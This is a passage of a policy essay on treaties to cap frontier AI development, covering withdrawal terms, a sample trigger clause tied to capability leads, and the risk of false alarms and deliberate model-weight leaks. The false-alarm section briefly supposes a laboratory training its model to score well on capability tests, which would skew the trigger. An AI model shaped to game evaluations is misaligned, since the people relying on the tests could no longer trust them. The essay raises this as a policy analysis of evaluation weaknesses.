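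The right to retaliate with gas did not protect a country that lacked the means to do so. Japan, which had signed the Geneva Protocol but not ratified it, used gas against China in the 1930s and 1940s. China was a party to the Protocol and had little means of retaliating.

Under a Hague-style clause, one small laboratory in a non-member state could end the whole AI agreement. The Geneva approach is also hard to copy. An army can use gas against one enemy and withhold it from others, but a company that trains a stronger model to keep up with China can use that model for any purpose. The 1938 escalator, which raised the limit on battleships without abolishing it, is a better precedent for AI.

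### Keeping the capacity to resume

The right to speed up is of little use to members that cannot do so quickly. Britain had this problem when it was free to build ships with 16-inch guns but had already ordered smaller guns. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt site would take 12. Members that dismantled their data centres could not rebuild them within the two or three months that a narrow lead allows.

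Member states could keep the chips running for customers and safety research, as IFP suggests, so the spare capacity would partly pay for itself. They would also need to keep their research teams together. But an outsider would see that the coalition could speed up AI development within weeks, and might reasonably doubt that it was holding back.

Some verification methods also conflict with readiness. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data freely among themselves but have only a low-bandwidth link to the outside, enough to answer users' questions but not to join a large training run efficiently. Restoring fast links throughout a data centre would take time. A limit that is harder to undo reassures other states more, but it also delays a response for longer.

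### Protecting members without frontier AI

Most members of a broad coalition would have no frontier AI lab. Letting an American company train models again would not give Estonia a model to defend its power grid. These members need some other protection, and providing it would block the fourth step of the exposure claim.

The assurances Ukraine received obliged nobody to come to its defence, so an AI agreement should specify the help it promises. It could require frontier states to give other members' cyber agencies access to defensive models within 30 days of the models' first outside use, and to give notice before withdrawing that access. IFP proposes a three-year American programme, Operation Patchlight, that would give defenders of critical infrastructure AI tools and free computing to repair software. Members could offer one another similar help.

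If the United States made such promises, it would lose the power to cut off foreign users, which it used in June 2026. Sharing powerful models with more organisations would also give thieves more targets. A small state could not force the United States to keep its promises. A copy of the model in the state's own data centre would protect it better than a promise, but that copy might be easier to steal.

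Software would not protect these members from an invasion either, so they would still need military allies. They would need them more if the coalition adopted MIRI's protective actions, because a state under attack might retaliate against the weakest member.

### Ending the limits without rewarding a dash

A member that leaves becomes an outsider that no longer limits its AI development, which is the second step of the exposure claim. Finke's July 2026 paper is about how an agreement that caps training compute should end, and it distinguishes conditions that raise the cap from those that terminate the agreement. None of the treaties Finke examined, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the NPT, has a condition for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mostly cover states that want to leave early.

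Finke grades possible conditions on accuracy (whether they track the real risk), verifiability (whether everyone can tell when they are met), sovereignty (how much freedom they leave each state), and precedent (how well they have worked before).

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
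| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

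The most accurate condition for relaxing the cap, progress in preparedness, is hard to define because experts disagree on what would make advanced AI safe. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement under which a new organisation proposes the conditions. If members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice.

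Finke sets the notice period for withdrawal at four months, the time it took to build the data centre. If an outsider obtains enough chips to match the members and starts building, Finke wants the members to be free of the rules before it can overtake them. But if they discover the site two months after construction starts, and only then give notice, they will still be bound for two months after it opens. Finke also assumes that China and all NATO members have joined, so any outsider starts far behind. With China outside, four months could be half the members' lead.

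Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if there were no capable outsider, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. That treaty is an odd example, because any member could end it on two years' notice, and Japan did.

Another weakness of a fixed expiry date is that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to race. Barnett warns that states might also stockpile chips before an agreement begins.

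To make leaving in order to race less attractive, members could agree that when one state gives notice, the others may resume development at once, while the departing state remains bound for four months and loses access to members' chips. A government planning to race would then start behind. The same rule would punish a government that left for an honest reason, and some states might refuse to join because of it. A departing state could also ignore the notice period. Members would still be wise not to copy the landmine convention's ban on leaving during a war.

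### A sample trigger clause

Suppose that democracies lead China by eight months, agree to work at half pace, and never want their lead to fall below three months. Their trigger could have these terms:

| Term | Sample text |
|---|---|
| What is measured | The members' lead in months, on unpublished tests of hacking, software engineering and AI research |
| Who measures it | CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute test each new outsider model separately, within two weeks of its release. Intelligence agencies report every three months on unreleased models and new data centres |
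| Level | Both institutes find a lead of less than five months, and find it again a month later with new questions |
| Response | Each member may return to full pace one month after the second result. It needs nobody's consent but must announce how far it will exceed the limits |

Other measurements would show more about the pace of development, but members could not make them in China. Infobae describes three that Anthropic has proposed: how much of its research is led by AI, how well it supervises its AI agents, and how much computing it uses for safety. All three require access to a company's internal data.

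Anthropic had to let the testing organisation METR examine its records before METR could report that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders find it hard to judge the rate. A Chinese laboratory outside the agreement would have no reason to invite such an examination.

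Tests of released models are the practical alternative, though they can miss recent progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on METR's report, points out that the acceleration is much clearer once the data include models that Anthropic had not released. The clause therefore also calls for intelligence reports, which could prompt extra tests or an emergency meeting but could not lift the limits by themselves.

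Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has units of equal size, so a ten-point gain may be a larger improvement at one level than at another. Measuring the lead in months avoids part of this problem, because the institutes need only find when a member's model first matched the outsider's present score, though the result still depends on which tests they choose.

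If outsiders kept their full pace, within six months the lead would fall to five months. Testing would then take two weeks, the repeat a month, the notice another month, and moving staff and chips back perhaps a month more. During those three and a half months the lead would shrink by 1.75 months, to 3.25, just above the minimum. If outsiders had sped up by a quarter, it would shrink to about 2.4 months. If they kept their usual pace but hid their best model for two months, it would shrink to 2.25 months.

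If members returned to full pace, their lead would stop shrinking but would not recover. They could slow down again only if chip controls or other problems then held the outsider back.

A sudden jump by an outsider could defeat the clause. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, Anthropic's models made more than eight months' worth of progress in two months. If an outsider five months behind made the same jump while members worked at half pace, it would be two months ahead before members were allowed to respond.

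### False alarms and deliberate leaks

A more sensitive trigger would catch some jumps sooner, but it would also go off by mistake more often. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on the company's own version of the index. If the two scales are comparable, Gemini 3 Pro's true score could be about two months of progress lower or four months higher. A model that was really six months behind could therefore look only four months behind and set off the trigger by mistake.

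If each monthly result had a 5% chance of wrongly showing a lead below five months, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Requiring a second, independent result would reduce it to about 3% but add another month's delay. The errors would not be fully independent if both institutes used similar questions or a laboratory had trained its model to do well on such tests. A clause that relied on the tests DeepSeek chose for V4 Pro would have been triggered immediately.

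Intelligence agencies could also mistake a cryptocurrency mine abroad for a secret AI training centre and frighten members into an emergency meeting. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that these mines have the same steady demand for electricity as AI data centres. The US government has identified 137 of them in the United States, the largest using up to 500 megawatts.

A false alarm could produce the race that members feared. They would return to full pace, and China would see them speed up but might not believe their explanation. It might then put more chips into training and copy the members' newer models, so its next test result would seem to confirm the alarm. By then, companies in member states would have hired staff and promised investors new products, so they would resist slowing down again. Members could reduce this risk by first moving from half pace to three-quarters, but they would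 then be slower to respond to a real threat.

Someone could also trigger the clause deliberately. Finke expects organisations with money at stake to try to meet any condition for relaxing the limits, whatever its purpose. An American company that wanted to race could weaken its defences against distillation, or an employee could give a model's weights to a Chinese laboratory. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Both institutes would then honestly report that the lead had collapsed, and the limits would end for the company responsible as well. A Chinese laboratory that relied on copying might welcome the faster American progress.

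Members could not ignore a leaked model, because it would be just as dangerous as one China had built itself. But having a stolen model would not show that China could build the next one. Members could give defenders better tools at once but return to full pace only if China's next model, trained without stolen weights, also passed the trigger level. They could also keep the limits in force for any company that caused the leak. But investigators would have to identify that company before the month's notice ran out, and a rival might plant evidence to keep it under the limits.
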